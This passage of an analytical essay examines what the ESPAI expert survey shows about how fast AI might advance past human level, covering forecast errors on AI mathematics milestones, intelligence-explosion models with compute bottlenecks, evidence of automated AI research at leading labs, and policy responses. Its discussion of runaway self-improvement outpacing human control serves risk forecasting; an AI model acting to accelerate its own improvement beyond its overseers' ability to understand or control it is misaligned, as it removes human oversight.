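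There is a dispute about how independent this was. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says its agents did not see their work before it was released, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their sessions helped improve its models. Even so, the run took the form the survey described, and it came less than three years after respondents had estimated a 50% chance of this happening within about 27 years.

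A related milestone was for AI to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". Respondents expected this at about the same time as the solution of a famous problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). That is routine and largely autonomous, but it is harder to judge whether the AI chose its own theorems.

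The errors on practical software tasks were smaller. Respondents gave AI at least even odds of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and of downloading and fine-tuning an open language model from a one-sentence instruction by the same year. Well before then, coding agents could do both. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in the early 2030s, but the problems AI solved in 2026 are far harder than Putnam problems.

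Some of the errors were in the other direction. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also included in 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates, so many of the earlier forecasts had come to look too optimistic. Better forecasters might not have foreseen the mathematics either. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026, after Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A single surprise does not show that a 10% forecast was wrong, but it suggests that forecasting skill did not help much here.

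Errors in the predicted dates for HLMI do not directly make the answers about superintelligence wrong, because those answers assume HLMI already exists. Nobody can check the two-year forecast until HLMI has existed for two years.

The predicted order of events is more relevant than the predicted dates. Respondents expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem slightly after machines could do everything. AI solved one while people were still better at many ordinary tasks, which suggests that respondents misjudged which abilities would be hard for AI to acquire. HLMI arrives only when AI masters the last task, and by then AI may have been far ahead of people in mathematics and programming for years. A respondent who pictured all abilities reaching human level at about the same time would have estimated the time to "vastly better" from a different starting point.

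## What do the answers show about how fast AI would advance past human level?

People have used expert polls about superintelligence to dismiss a fast takeoff, argue for preparing for one, and anchor their own forecasts. The ESPAI medians support some of these uses better than others.

### Can planners ignore a fast takeoff?

The argument for ignoring it goes like this:

1. AI researchers give superintelligence within two years of HLMI only about a 10% chance.
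2. They understand AI well enough for others to rely on that estimate.
3. Planners can therefore assume that a fast takeoff will not happen.

Grace and her coauthors did not take the third step in 2017, when they called explosive progress improbable but possible. Etzioni came closer when he used his poll of AAAI Fellows to dismiss the threat from superintelligent AI, but he had asked them when it would arrive, not how fast AI would advance past human level.

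The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because 10% is a substantial risk. Engineers build dams to withstand floods much rarer than that. The two-year figure also leaves out a takeoff lasting five years, which would still allow little time to pass laws and correct them.

A larger problem is that the survey may start counting too late.

### When does the clock start?

HLMI includes physical work such as wiring a house, but the current debate usually starts from automated AI research and development (R&D), when AI does most or all of the work of building better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, gives several reasons to expect AI R&D to be automated before most other work. It is mainly digital and often has clear measures of success, and AI companies have a strong commercial motive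 to automate it and detailed data on how their own staff do it.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two milestones that could both come before HLMI and that don't require robots able to do physical work such as repairing a roof. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

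Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2029 and far surpasses the best experts at all office work in 2030, but robots master the last manual jobs only in 2040. HLMI then arrives in 2040, and the ESPAI's two-year period ends in 2042. A respondent who expected this could reasonably give a low chance of AI being vastly better at *all* professions by 2042, because machines would only just have overtaken electricians, even though AI would have far surpassed human researchers a decade earlier. Another respondent with the same expectations might give a high chance, thinking that such capable AI would soon improve the robots too.

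Most respondents probably did not picture this order of events. In 2023, they forecast that AI researchers would be replaced later than HLMI would arrive, which suggests that they considered AI research one of the hardest jobs to automate. If so, their 10% estimate applies to a feedback loop that starts at about the same time as HLMI, and is a poor guide to one that starts years earlier.

The survey's question about the intelligence explosion argument is closer to the current debate, because it is about a scenario in which AI does nearly all research and development. The median answer was "about even chance", which is much higher than 10%. But the question covers research in every field, so it still doesn't closely match that debate.

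### Would the loop speed up or fade?

Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use better software almost immediately, while new chips and data centers take years to build. In their account, AI systems do research that improves AI software. The same chips can then run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which improve the software further.

Whether software progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the research effort that a fixed stock of chips can supply. If r is above 1, this is more than enough effort to keep the same pace, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, the next doubling comes later because the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown faster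 than the research workforce.

In the model that Chan and colleagues use, with A for software quality and c for a constant,

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β), and r = λ / β

Here λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Averaging estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this case with two others. All three start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

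| | r ≈ 1.4 | r = 1 | r ≈ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| Total time for nine doublings (about 500-fold) | 17 months | 40 months | 12.5 years |

In the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress takes about five weeks.

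The estimates behind this are very uncertain. The central values of r in the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The λ value of 1.40 is also strange, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that λ is normally at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.4, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17.

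Chan and colleagues also point out that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, so r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing so fast. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and counting them could raise r.

An r below 1 would not rule out superintelligence within two years. The table starts every case at today's pace, but full automation could raise that pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. If this made progress ten times faster at the outset, nine doublings at r ≈ 0.6 would take only 15 months, even though progress would be slowing the whole time.

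Ord adds that such models describe a "labour explosion", with ever more AI workers, rather than a rise in intelligence. The difference matters less for the ESPAI, because the survey counts "vastly cheaper" as "vastly better". If the cost of running AI halved every 4.5 months, it would fall about 40-fold in the two years after HLMI, even if progress did not accelerate. Robots would not become cheaper at that rate, and 40-fold may not count as "vastly". Still, a respondent who took the note about cost seriously and expected recent trends to continue should probably have answered more than 10%.

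### What could slow it down?

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research output as dependent on cognitive labor and computing power. If labor is a poor substitute for computing power, adding only labor soon stops helping.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on labor L and computing power K, the pace of progress is

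Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a more negative ρ means that one input is a worse substitute for the other. If K stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2, a thousand times as much labor makes research about 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 24 times as fast. No amount of labor can make it more than 32 times as fast. If ρ is −1, the ceiling is only twofold. An explosion could therefore be dramatic or barely noticeable depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

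How fast AI would advance past human level seems to depend on how large experiments must be to be useful. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already learn some things about large models from very small ones, but nobody knows whether that will be enough.

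Tasks that AI cannot do may also limit the speed of progress. If a tenth of the work in each project had to be done in sequence at human speed, the project could go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. There is no good data on which tasks these would be. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028, so further progress will depend more on synthetic data and on tasks whose results AI can check.

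Progress also depends on how long each trip around the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. He shows that growth can shoot up toward infinity only if this time shrinks toward zero, and he expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when the generation time can shrink no further. In the r ≈ 1.4 case, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training runs can now take three months or more. If every doubling needed its own three-month run, the nine doublings would take 29 months instead of 17, which is still quick by the standards of most institutions. Developers might avoid part of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run.

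### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. According to GovAI's summary of their paper, AI systems at OpenAI routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days.

If the 26% of tasks took no time and the rest went at the old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from AI's help with the other 74%, so the share of tasks alone doesn't determine how fast research would go.

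METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic in November were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who had forecast faster progress than most people, estimated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

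Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. For a time, public data also seemed to conflict with the conclusion. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that an independent index by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when one includes unreleased models, which would explain the conflict.

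In an intelligence explosion, AI progress would sustain itself and keep accelerating without additional human staff or chips. Anthropic is still adding both, so even a doubling of speed is not yet an explosion. Chan and colleagues judged in September that AI had not reached that threshold, though newer systems were probably approaching it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's other November result, measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

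Real projects are messier than the tasks METR tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If both the extrapolated and internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

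Models did worst at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since designing evaluations is part of AI research, the METR result is direct evidence that some of that research is still hard to automate, though it does not show how long that will last.

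In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement said there was a "real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, but that the size of the acceleration was hard to predict. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

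The statement is useful evidence about a group that the ESPAI underrepresents, but it is not a survey. It gives no probabilities and does not show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance could have signed it without contradicting the ESPAI median.

Skeptics now tend to question the speed and scale of the change. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes a "responsible" skepticism that accepts rapid progress but expects self-improvement to be slower and its results more uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They take automated AI research seriously but don't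 assume it leads to superintelligence.

Their argument applies most directly to the ESPAI's question about a tenfold speedup in global technology, which would require hospitals, factories and regulators to change. It is weaker against a speedup inside an AI company, where a few thousand people who already use the tools would have to reorganize their own work.

### Does a 10% chance justify preparing?

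In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against reading too much into expert polls, but he thought the answers at least made the topic "worth a closer look". A stronger version of the argument is that a 10% chance of such a large change is enough to justify preparing for it. The premises are that the chance is not negligible, that an unprepared society could suffer enormous harm, and that preparation would reduce the harm by more than it costs.

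The surveys support only the first premise. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the damage from a fast takeoff. At a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, the measure is worth its cost if the expected damage from one exceeds $100 billion. At 1%, the bottom-quartile answer in 2016, the damage has to exceed $1 trillion. Many people would accept either damage figure for a change this large, so the argument holds even if the median is ten times too high. However, the expected damage has to account for the chance that a fast takeoff goes well, and the surveyed medians do not show how likely that is.

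The third premise depends on which policy is proposed. Fist and Khan favor steps that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown, such as making companies more open about their automated research. A long halt to AI development would delay medical and economic benefits, so it needs much stronger support than a poll can give. Timing also matters, because a plan that begins at HLMI would be useless if automated research had already made AI far more capable than human experts.

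### Should forecasters start from the median?

Grace's defense of pooled judgments suggests a more modest use of the medians, 10% and 60%. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so a forecaster without strong evidence could start with these figures and adjust them.

Pooling the answers is reasonable if the respondents' errors are mostly independent, because many of them then cancel out. It doesn't correct an error that most respondents share, and the assumption that AI research would be among the last jobs to be automated may be such an error. Pooling has failed before. Dan Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025.

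The 2023 answers also predate all the evidence on automated research described here. A forecaster who starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and thinks this evidence is three times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not should move to 25% (odds of 3 to 9). A forecaster who thinks the evidence is equally likely either way should stay at 10%. The survey does not show which of them is right. A forecaster interested in what follows automated AI research needs a different starting figure.
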